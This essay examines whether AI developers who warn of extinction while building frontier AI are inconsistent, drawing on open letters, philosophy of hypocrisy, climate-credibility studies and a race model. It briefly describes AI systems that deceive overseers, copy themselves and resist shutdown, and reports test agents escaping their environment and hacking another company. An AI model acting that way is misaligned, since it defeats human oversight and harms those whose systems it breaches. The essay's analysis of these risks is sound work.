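# Warning of AI Catastrophe While Building AI: Are the Calls for Regulation Consistent?

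## Who warns of AI catastrophe, what do they ask for, and what work do they do?

Since 2023, many of the scientists and executives who develop artificial intelligence have said publicly that it could kill or disempower humanity, and have asked governments to regulate it. Many of them have also kept developing it, most visibly at frontier companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier AI). Critics call this hypocrisy, marketing or an attempt to shut out competitors. Defenders reply that someone in a race can reasonably ask for a rule that binds everyone. Both sides tend to treat the people who give these warnings as one group, but its members have signed different statements, asked for different things and do different work.

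The dispute reached a mass audience on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model absorbs vast amounts of data, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out, and added that this was not a marketing stunt. CTech's *Gambling with our lives* gives the fullest account of his thread. Coxon accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. He wrote that many colleagues at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while those at Anthropic understood it well but raced anyway because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

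Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic and leads its alignment science (the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend), replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote in a post that Axios reprinted in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, and he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team at the company, added that more senior employees were more concerned. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Marks was writing in a personal capacity.

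Coxon and Hubinger thus held much the same view of the danger but made opposite decisions about their jobs. Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He expected competitive pressure to make it cut corners later, and he objected to joining the race at all.

### What the warners fear

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death or enormous damage, whether or not humanity survives; laws define it by thresholds of deaths or cost. People who warn of either usually have in mind one of three routes, which Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* sets out. The first is misuse, in which someone uses a powerful model to design a biological weapon, mount a devastating cyberattack or cripple critical infrastructure. The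 second is loss of control, in which a system whose goals differ from what its developers intended deceives its overseers, copies itself and resists being shut down. The differences may stay hidden until the system has more freedom to act. The third is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, so progress accelerates. This would make loss of control more dangerous, because people would have less time to notice a fault in one generation of systems before it built the next. Coxon later told the news agency AFP, in an interview published as The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), that the process could compress decades of AI research into months and lead to highly dangerous systems by the end of 2027.

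Public estimates of the risk from AI are hard to compare because they cover different outcomes and periods. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and a Nobel laureate, has given a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke in 2025 of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Hubinger's figure has a ten-year limit. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, gave no number, but he expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if developers build it without more robust alignment. All of these are personal judgements, since there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency, and a 10% estimate can simply express deep uncertainty about a technology without precedent. The exact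 figure matters little for the question of consistency, because almost nobody would board an aircraft if its chief safety engineer gave even the lowest of these estimates for a disaster, and several of the people giving them build AI themselves.

### The open letters, 2023 to 2026

Fortune (2026) counted at least four occasions since 2023 when more senior people had said much the same as Coxon. The main public record of those warnings is a series of open letters, which differ considerably in what their signatories wanted done.

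The series begins in March 2023 with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to cover all the key actors and to be verifiable by outsiders. If the companies did not agree quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit. The signatories also asked lawmakers for many other measures, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Work on AI in general could continue, as the institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter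 Calling for a Pause* (2023), and so could the use of systems already on the market. The pause would have burdened the few companies able to train a system more powerful than GPT-4.

One passage in the letter is an early version of the consistency charge. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit the growth of the computing power they used. The letter quoted this statement and added, "We agree. That point is now." The signatories included Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture (Fortune, 2023). Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, also signed, and the number of signatures eventually passed 31,000. But two months later, Roose (2023) observed in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of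 Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that few of the signatories came from the leading laboratories.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other risks to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei all signed it, as did Bengio and Hinton. Hinton had left Google that month to speak more freely. Meta's leaders did not sign, as the organisers pointed out in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

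Altman had criticised the March letter for its lack of "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The new text hardly had more nuance, but it had dropped the pause, as a second Fortune report (2023) pointed out. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the statement was deliberately short because a menu of thirty interventions would have diluted the message, and the aim was to unite people who disagreed about remedies. He described it as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who until then had voiced their fears only in private. The statement is therefore valuable evidence of what they were prepared to say they believed, but it is nearly useless as a test of their conduct, since a chief executive could sign it without changing his company's plans.

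On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute announced a call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which it defined as AI able to outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reproduces the announcement, in which the signatories ask that the prohibition stay in force until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be developed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The institute favoured continued work on controllable tools for medicine, energy and education. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. He is formally right, because the proposal sets conditions for lifting the prohibition. But it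 would have stopped the companies' most ambitious work at once, given that a senior alignment researcher such as Hubinger says his own employer has no plan for meeting the first condition.

The coalition was unusually broad. It included Bengio, Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen and Prince Harry. The number of signatories later reached 134,015. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter. The company executives highlighted in the newsletter were Mostaque and Peng Zhang, not the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, who had all signed the May 2023 statement.

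In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Altman called it "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*), and several later calls for restraint cite it.

A week after the disclosure, on 28 July, employees of the frontier companies published their own letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They added that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked only that the US government support international work on the technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier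 of automated AI development". Pacing means slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. The signatories include Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google. The letter's page listed 1,171 names at one early count and more than 1,300 by September.

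The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) cites Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them and said they wanted to be able to pause later, with a third party to support it. CNN ran its story, by Gold, under the headline *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, which, taken literally, makes the signatories' return to work the next morning seem more contradictory than it was. Some signatories did want more than the letter asked for. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in his personal comment that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". But Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination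 to pace automated research*. He signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language. Anthropic had already called, on 4 June, for a globally coordinated mechanism for a pause. The letter therefore did not set staff against management. The leadership's support makes the companies more likely to cooperate with a scheme for pacing, and helps explain why the letter demands nothing of them.

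Most employees did not sign either. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, cites a tally by Andrew Trask that compares first-day signatures with LinkedIn headcounts. By that rough measure, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, though the share was much higher among the best-known researchers. A copy of the list saved that day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. An anonymous signature still shows that someone inside is worried, but outsiders cannot compare it with the signer's work.

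Mowshowitz thought the wording was about as strong as it could be without losing the important signatories. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation far more pessimistic about superintelligence, thought it was too soft. He argued that if experts disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of destroying civilisation, the authorities would close it immediately, and its engineers would look bad if they opened a joint statement with the prospect of better commutes.

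More calls followed in the autumn, most of them more specific. On 24 September the civil society groups CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement (*Statement on RSI 2026*, 2026). Days later Hinton and Bengio joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automated AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion" (Stan, *The window for action may close*, 2026). In October 463 experts from 34 countries, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell, asked developers to cut models capable of cyberattacks off from the internet by default. They also asked for an international body to set containment standards and a duty to report every containment failure to it (dpa-AFX, *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*). Like some other calls, theirs relied on the July incident and others like it. The signatories accused the laboratories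 of reckless negligence (translated from Infobae, *Más de 400 científicos acusaron a los laboratorios de IA de negligencia*, 2026).

Of the four main letters, the two from March 2023 and October 2025 made demands that would have forced somebody to stop work. Scientists, public figures and some company researchers signed them, but few heads of leading laboratories did. Those heads signed the letters of May 2023 and July 2026, which obliged nobody to stop. A cynic will say that they support restraint as long as they give up nothing. But they may oppose a pause for one company, or a ban of uncertain length, and sincerely want a brake that works on all companies together. The signatures alone don't show which explanation is right.

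### Four groups of warners

The signatories fall roughly into four groups: academics with no stake in an AI company, researchers who work for one, executives and founders, and campaigners who want a ban. The charge of inconsistency means something different for each group.

Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal who shared a Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks. He signed all three of the main letters open to him. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* mentions that he also founded LawZero, a non-profit for AI safety, in 2025. He is not building superintelligence himself, so little in his present work conflicts with his call for companies to stop building it. His past research helped make today's systems possible, and one can ask whether he should have seen the danger sooner. But failing to foresee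 it would hardly make him inconsistent, since he changed his mind and then acted on his new view. Hinton's case is similar, except that he also used to work at Google.

Hubinger's position is more awkward. He works for one of the companies in the race and says that its product may kill everyone. Yet he does not set Anthropic's pace, and his job is to make the systems safer. He can withdraw only his own labour and the credibility his name lends the company. Coxon considered moving to a safety role before he left and decided against it. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* quotes him as saying, "Even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race." Whether Hubinger is acting against his own beliefs depends on the effect of his staying. It would be a mistake to judge him as if he were doing Coxon's old job, because a pretraining researcher makes models more capable directly, while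 an alignment researcher does so, if at all, as a side effect.

The question is much broader for Amodei. He signed in May 2023 and again in July 2026, and he called for "mandatory safety testing" the day before the second letter appeared. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) lists this among several of his positions. Unlike Hubinger, he has a large say in what Anthropic trains, when it releases a model and which laws it supports. Anthropic, which he leads, was valued at $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market in November 2026. Observers can compare his requests to governments with his company's decisions, its earlier promises and its commercial interests, and a mismatch with any of these would matter more than it would for an employee.

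Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, is a representative campaigner. His institute organised the March 2023 letter and the October 2025 statement, and in November 2026 it published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Tegmark also does AI research as a professor at MIT. This is consistent with the 2025 statement, which covers superintelligence and not other AI research. The campaigners' difficulty is that part of their evidence is the testimony of the developers they condemn. Russell, for example, defended the 2025 statement by citing the significant chance of extinction that developers themselves acknowledge. Campaigners who argue this way need the developers' warnings to be sincere and informed, so they cannot also dismiss those warnings as sales talk.

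People move between these groups, so signatories may no longer hold the jobs they had when they signed. Dragan and Dawn Song signed the extinction statement in 2023 as professors at Berkeley. By July 2026 Dragan was a vice-president at Google and Song was listed as one at Meta. Coxon moved in the opposite direction. In his September thread he wrote that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving model capabilities. news.at's *KI-Experte erneuert Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"* (2026) reports that he was milder before the New York City Council on 5 October, saying that some kind of slowdown at the frontier might be necessary. On 19 November, outside Anthropic's headquarters, he said that the company should refuse to pursue recursive self-improvement, while protesters there called for a ban on models that can build their own successors.

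He had resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, but he still owned shares in OpenAI. At Stanford University on 9 November, he called them "blood money" and said he was keeping them because he liked money. A few days later, after much ridicule, he promised to give their full value to AI safety organisations but did not say which.

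## What kind of inconsistency are they accused of?

Within two days of Coxon's resignation, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* had asked the obvious question about warnings like his, "Then why are you racing to build it?" When companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars on developing AI, critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing". These two accusations are hard to reconcile. A hypocrite, in the usual sense, believes the warning and acts against it, whereas someone who spreads fear to sell a product may not believe the warning at all. If he doesn't, building AI doesn't go against his beliefs.

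### The missing premise

Written out, the position that critics find incoherent has three parts:

1. AI may kill everyone.
2. I help to build it.
3. The state should restrain the people who build it, including me.

The claims that AI is dangerous, that the speaker works for an AI company and that a law would be a good idea can all be true together, so they do not contradict each other. A fisherman who warns that cod stocks may collapse, keeps fishing for cod and votes for quotas does not contradict himself either, though his neighbours may think badly of him.

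To produce a conflict, the critic has to add a premise that usually goes unspoken:

4. Nobody ought to contribute to something that he believes may kill everyone.

If the speaker accepts this too, it follows that he is doing something he ought not to do. That is not yet a contradiction, because people often do what they think is wrong. The philosopher G. A. Cohen's lecture *Political Philosophy and Personal Behavior*, subtitled *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?*, discusses the same problem for wealthy people who believe in equality. Cohen thought it "as easy as pie" to act against one's own moral beliefs. A person is inconsistent only if he also maintains that his behaviour fits his principles. A researcher who accepts premise 4 and carries on can therefore stay consistent by admitting that he is in the wrong. If he thinks he is doing nothing wrong, he has to reject the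 premise or explain why his case is an exception.

Most people allow exceptions. Almost any powerful technology has some remote chance of ending in disaster, so "may" has to mean more than "conceivably". This doesn't excuse Hubinger, who puts the chance above 10%. People also accept dangerous work that reduces a danger, as when virologists grow lethal viruses to develop vaccines. They are lenient towards someone whose contribution makes no difference, though a junior engineer can claim this more easily than a chief executive. Some would allow the gamble for enormous benefits, such as cures for diseases that kill millions. But a surgeon needs the patient's consent for a risky operation, and nobody has asked the rest of humanity for theirs. The exception AI developers invoke most often is the race with less careful companies.

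### Five charges

People ordinarily use the word "hypocrisy" for many different things. Shea, in *Hypocrisy as Two-Faced*, calls it a "ragbag" of behaviours and attitudes. O'Brien and Whelan (2022), in *Hypocrisy in Politics*, find that conduct called hypocritical can stem from lying, self-deception, double standards or weakness of will. They complain that people make the same accusation against all of these, although some are much worse than others. The dispute about AI involves at least five separate charges.

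| Charge | What would establish it | What would follow for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory beliefs | Two statements from the same period that cannot both be true | At least one is false, and legislators need other evidence to find out which |
| Self-defeating action | Evidence that the danger is greater than it would have been without the person's work | A stronger case for binding rules, since good intentions were not enough |
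| Hypocrisy | The speaker holds others to a standard that he regularly breaks in similar circumstances | The rule must cover the speaker too, but its merits are unchanged |
| Insincerity | Private statements or choices that make little sense if the speaker believes the warning | Legislators should disregard his testimony and look for other grounds |
| Conflict of interest | The speaker gains if people believe the warning or adopt a particular rule | Independent people should check the claim and draft the rule |

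Contradictory beliefs are harder to find than the rhetoric suggests. Axios remarked that AI's builders describe the future as miraculous or apocalyptic, sometimes both at once, but it is coherent to think that the same technology could cure cancer or escape control. It would be a contradiction if an executive told senators that extinction was a serious possibility and told investors in the same month that it was not. The timing matters because people change their minds, as Hinton did. Aikin (2008), in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*, gives the example of an atheist whose opponent objects that he was once an altar boy.

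People can defeat their own goals while being entirely honest. For example, someone might found a company to make AI safe, and its success might frighten competitors into moving faster. The founder's sincerity doesn't rebut the charge of inconsistency, because the charge concerns the company's effects. Proving it would require comparing the actual world with one in which the company never existed. The evidence for such comparisons is indirect and is the subject of a separate debate.

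A charge of hypocrisy depends first on what the speaker demands of other people. An executive who wants a law that binds every company, including his, asks his rivals to accept only what he would accept himself. If he condemned them for training larger models while he trained one too, or called for a law and then lobbied for an exemption from it, the charge would hold. Aikin adds two conditions that people often forget. The first is that the circumstances must be similar. A father who sends his child to bed at half past seven and stays up himself has no double standard, because children need more sleep. The second is that the lapse must be a habit. A vegetarian who gives in once to a plate of ribs is weak-willed rather than hypocritical, and her belief about meat may still be sincere. Training frontier models year after year is a habit, so a developer has to rely on the first condition and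 show that his situation differs from that of the people he criticises.

Critics often infer insincerity from hypocrisy. *A.I. Developers Say Their Product Creates a 'Risk of Extinction'*, a commentary on the 2023 extinction statement, accepted the warning from the researchers and academics who had signed but not from the executives, whose "obvious hypocrisy" made them hard to take seriously. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, went further in Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses 'Risk of Extinction'*. She called the statement "a media stunt" that made AI look more powerful than it was and drew attention away from the harm AI was already doing.

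Ryan Calo, a law professor at the same university, distinguished more carefully between insincerity and a conflict of interest. Writing in Undark in 2023, he granted that most of the signatories were genuinely worried about extinction, but still thought it fair to ask "why Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork". It costs a company less to talk about a distant threat than to deal with the bias, surveillance and job losses its products cause today, and a technology that could end the world sounds worth investing in. A company can gain both advantages without anyone lying. A doctor paid by a drug company may be right about the drug, but a sensible patient would want a second opinion. Calo also noted that Altman had warned the European Union that OpenAI would leave if the rules became too burdensome. So companies can have a financial interest in avoiding regulation as well as in shaping it,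 depending on the rule.

### Why "you do it too" does not refute a warning

Logicians call the reply "you do it too" *tu quoque*, and textbooks list it as a fallacy. In Aikin's main example, a father tells his son not to smoke because it is unhealthy and addictive, and the son answers that his father smokes. Smoking is harmful whether or not the father does it, and if anything, he may know more about addiction than a non-smoker does. Similarly, whether an AI system could deceive its overseers depends on the system, not on Amodei's job.

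Aikin thinks the son still has a point if his argument is stated more carefully. The father doesn't follow his own advice, which suggests that he doesn't really believe it, and someone who doesn't believe his own advice is no authority on the matter. This argument has a more modest conclusion than the textbook version. It gives the son a reason to stop taking his father's word for it, but not a reason to think that smoking is safe.

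The reply therefore matters more when listeners are relying on the speaker's word. They can judge a published experiment or a documented security incident without trusting him. But Axios points out that AI companies work with models for weeks before the public sees them, and have early training data on future models months ahead. When an insider bases a warning on what he has seen of these models, outsiders have to decide whether he means it.

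Running an AI company is evidence that an executive doesn't believe his own warning only if a believer would be less likely to run one. Suppose a listener starts with even odds that the executive is sincere. If the listener thinks a believer is half as likely as a non-believer to run an AI company, learning that the executive runs one should move the odds to two to one against sincerity. If both are equally likely to run one, the listener learns nothing about his sincerity. Critics tend to assume that believers would avoid the industry. That is a reasonable guess about most dangerous industries, but less so about AI, which some people went into because they were afraid of it.

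Cohen argued that a person can also show belief in a norm he regularly breaks by sincerely criticising others who break it or sincerely regretting his own failure, and that the sacrifice this involves is a sign of sincerity. Hubinger's public statement that his employer has no plan for aligning superintelligence fits this description, since a senior employee who says this is likely to displease his company.

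Some people use the hypocrisy charge to argue that a proposal is unworkable because even its advocates do not live by it. Aikin describes a counter he calls "tu quoque judo", in which the accused turns the accuser's attack to his own advantage. An AI developer can reply that if people who fear extinction still cannot bring themselves to stop, voluntary restraint is evidently not enough, which is a reason to pass a law. This reply works only for someone who is asking for a law. It would undermine a company that asked the public to trust its self-restraint.

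### Standing to blame

Philosophers usually explain what is wrong with hypocrisy in terms of standing to blame, the moral right to criticise others. O'Brien and Whelan observe that to call someone a hypocrite is to say "You cannot say it!" or to criticise his character, and that neither amounts to saying "You're wrong!". They mention a chief medical officer who told the public to stay at home during the pandemic and then travelled to her second home. Her trip has no bearing on whether the lockdown was good policy. In their view, even if hypocrisy in politics is bad, calling it out is worse, because it silences speakers and distracts from the issue. This view goes too far when applied to AI companies, because the proposed laws would govern the companies' own conduct, whereas the officer's trip was incidental to the pandemic.

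The Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, and Isserow and Klein, in *Hypocrisy and Moral Authority*, both point out that a mismatch between words and deeds is not enough to explain why hypocrites should lose the right to criticise. R. Jay Wallace's influential explanation begins with moral address, the practice of holding one another to account. On his account, everyone has an interest in being spared other people's condemnation. The hypocrite exposes others to it for conduct that he excuses in himself, and so treats his own interests as more important than theirs. Philosophers still dispute this account. *Why the Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All* (2024) defends a view of this kind against three challenges. Isserow and Klein argue instead that hypocrites undermine their own claim to moral authority, which they can do in several ways.

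On Wallace's account, people who warn about AI are less open to criticism than their critics suppose. Warning that AI could kill everyone is making a claim about the world, and calling for a law is making a proposal, so neither blames anybody. A developer's standing to blame others becomes an issue when he condemns other developers. Even then, he is not claiming special treatment if he openly includes himself in the criticism.

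Cohen identified a second way to lose standing. *Casting the First Stone* (2006) opens with Israel's ambassador to Britain, who had said that no grievance could justify deliberately targeting civilians. Cohen set aside whether this was true and asked whether the ambassador was in a position to condemn the people who did it. A critic may face the retort "look who's talking" because he does the same kind of thing himself, or the retort that he is involved because he helped bring about the act he condemns. An AI executive who calls his rivals reckless could face both if he trains similar models and his releases spurred the rivals on. A safety researcher who has never trained a frontier model escapes the first retort, though perhaps not the second if his work makes an AI company's products easier to sell. Neither retort makes the condemnation false, and the executive would still have to answer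 it if Bengio made it.

### Favouring a rule one does not follow alone

Cohen's lecture on rich egalitarians is the closest philosophical treatment of the developers' usual defence, that they want a rule for everyone. He asked why people who want the state to take much of their money don't give it away when the state doesn't take it, and he admitted he was one of them.

An egalitarian might reply that she prefers an equal society and that this preference implies nothing about how to live in an unequal one. Cohen accepted that this was logically consistent but called logical consistency "a very thin thing". He cared about the reason behind the belief. If she favours equality because inequality is unjust, the money she keeps is part of the injustice, and she could use it to help those who suffer from it. If she favours equality because she hates the division between rich and poor, giving her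 money away might do nothing to reduce that division, and she can keep it without inconsistency.

The same test applies to arguments for restraining AI. If a developer wants regulation because companies are risking the lives of people who never agreed to it, his reason applies to his own work whatever his competitors do. Coxon made this argument, and he left. A developer who wants regulation because the whole field is moving faster than safety research has a reason that may not apply to his work considered by itself, since the field might move just as fast without him. So it matters which reason a developer gives in public, and whether he could give it while keeping his job.

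Cohen then considered the excuses rich egalitarians give for keeping their money. Many say that giving it away would make only a tiny difference. He answered that rescuing twenty people from misery matters a great deal to those twenty, even if five million are in misery. He took more seriously two arguments from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who thought a person could reasonably accept a tax yet refuse to give the same sum voluntarily. The first was that voluntary giving puts too much strain on the will. Cohen dismissed this because a single instruction to the bank can arrange the giving for years. The second was that a person who gives when others do not falls behind his peers, and so do his children. Cohen thought this had some substance, and that a person could "in full consistency" support the tax while resisting large sacrifices without it. He also allowed that some rich people need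 their wealth to reach those in power and advance the cause, and thought it "sheer dogmatism" to say that this could never be a good reason for keeping it. Frontier companies argue similarly that only a developer at the frontier has any influence over how AI turns out.

Cohen did not reach a verdict on the rich egalitarian, and his arguments help AI developers less than they might hope, because a developer whose warning is right adds to a danger, while the professor who keeps his salary fails to relieve an injustice. As a child in Montreal, Cohen had known wealthy communists who were more like the developer, including one who was reputedly a tough boss in the clothing trade. He saw "no prospect" of reconciling communism with being tough on one's own workers. A developer whose only defense is that stopping alone would lose him money or status is in much the same position as that boss, because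 such losses are trivial beside a 10% chance of extinction. He needs the stronger claim that stopping alone would leave the danger as great or make it greater.

### What hypocrisy does to an audience

Audiences do hold a speaker's conduct against him, whatever logicians think, and the best measurements of this come from climate science. After Shahzeen Attari, a researcher at Indiana University, gave a seminar on energy use, a member of the audience told her, "You flew to this meeting", and asked why he should listen to her. She recalls in Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect* that she thought the objection was irrelevant and underhanded. She and two colleagues, David Krantz and Elke Weber, later tested how much a speaker's conduct matters to audiences.

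*IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (Indiana University, 2016) summarises their first study, in which about 3,000 Americans took two online surveys. Each participant read one of 18 randomly assigned short stories about a climate researcher who advises an audience to save energy. The stories gave different details about the researcher's own habits. Participants rated the researcher's credibility on six items, which the team combined into a scale from −1 to +1. A researcher who used little energy at home scored +0.55 on average, and one who used a lot scored 0.00. Flying reduced credibility less than high home energy use did, although flying usually accounts for more of a researcher's emissions. Buying carbon offsets improved the researcher's credibility but did not fully restore it.

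People who warn about AI mostly ask for laws, so the follow-up is more relevant. In *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) recruited 3,646 Americans through Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Participants read stories in which an eminent climate researcher recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. When asked about his own home, the researcher described either a modest house on green electricity or a large one with a high energy bill. Credibility averaged +0.51 for the frugal researcher and +0.07 for the wasteful one, a gap of more than a fifth of the scale. Support for the policy fell much less, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. For renewable energy, the most popular policy, the gap was only 0.07 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

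Attari and colleagues also found that people who rated the researcher as credible were far more likely to back his policy. Of the 81 participants who gave him the highest ratings in the carbon tax story, 69 supported the tax, compared with 4 of the 34 who gave him the lowest. Participants' views of the tax may have influenced these ratings, because they stated those views first and people who dislike a tax may distrust whoever proposes it. The 0.2 points are a better estimate of the effect of his conduct, because the study randomly assigned which house he lived in. Part of the drop in credibility only reflects that participants noticed the mismatch, since one of the six items in the credibility score asked whether the researcher's behaviour matched his advice.

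In a further experiment, 1,772 people read about the researcher cutting his emissions after years of high ones. His credibility returned to about the level of someone whose emissions had always been low, even when he had only partly reformed. All these results come from people reading invented stories, and the participants in the policy study were more liberal and better educated than Americans in general. The team did not know how long the effects last or whether they change people's political behavior.

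The effect probably runs in the same direction for AI, but its size is likely to differ. A climate researcher's house adds almost nothing to global warming, while a frontier company is a main source of the danger it describes, and its executives grow rich from it. Both differences should make an audience harsher. But the fictional researcher broke his own advice to save energy, whereas an executive who asks for a law has usually not told anyone to stop building AI. Attari and colleagues suspected that many participants excuse flying as part of a researcher's job, and some people may excuse AI research in the same way. AI developers also have a claim to be heard that the owner of a large house lacks, because they learned about the systems by building them. The reform experiment suggests that people like Coxon, who stop before they speak out, may be believed more easily. However, they also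 lose access to unreleased models, so their warnings become less well informed over time.

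## Can it be rational to race while asking to be restrained?

A developer who says that stopping alone would not reduce the danger is describing a collective action problem, in which each party does better by taking an action, though all would be better off if none took it. A fisherman who votes for quotas faces the same problem, because staying in port alone would save almost no cod. *Pacing the Frontier* relied on this argument in July 2026, and Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in his comment on the letter that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

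Someone who reasons this way can consistently race and ask for a law, because his rivals would carry on if he stopped, whereas a law would stop them too. But this defence depends on facts that the people who use it rarely state, such as how much danger their own work adds and how much worse a catastrophe would be than losing the race. Models of AI races help because building one requires putting a number on each of these.

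### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

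A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where teams don't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others pick.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth about AI research in 2013. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than a rival's win. The cut also adds ε of risk in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The team keeps cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the loss, at s = μ/(en). The probability of disaster is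 then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

According to the formula, when there are more teams, each has a lower chance of winning to begin with, so it bears less of the risk it adds and cuts its precautions further. Greater enmity between teams also leads them to cut precautions further. A larger μ makes the race safer because winning then depends more on talent than on haste.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, since it has little chance of winning otherwise. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team wins, but it cuts its precautions when the runner-up is close behind. The table gives the probability of disaster from their formulas for maximum enmity (e = 1) and μ = 2. This value of μ means that capabilities vary by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping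 every precaution.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams nearly always increase the danger. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and μ is large. In that case, only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

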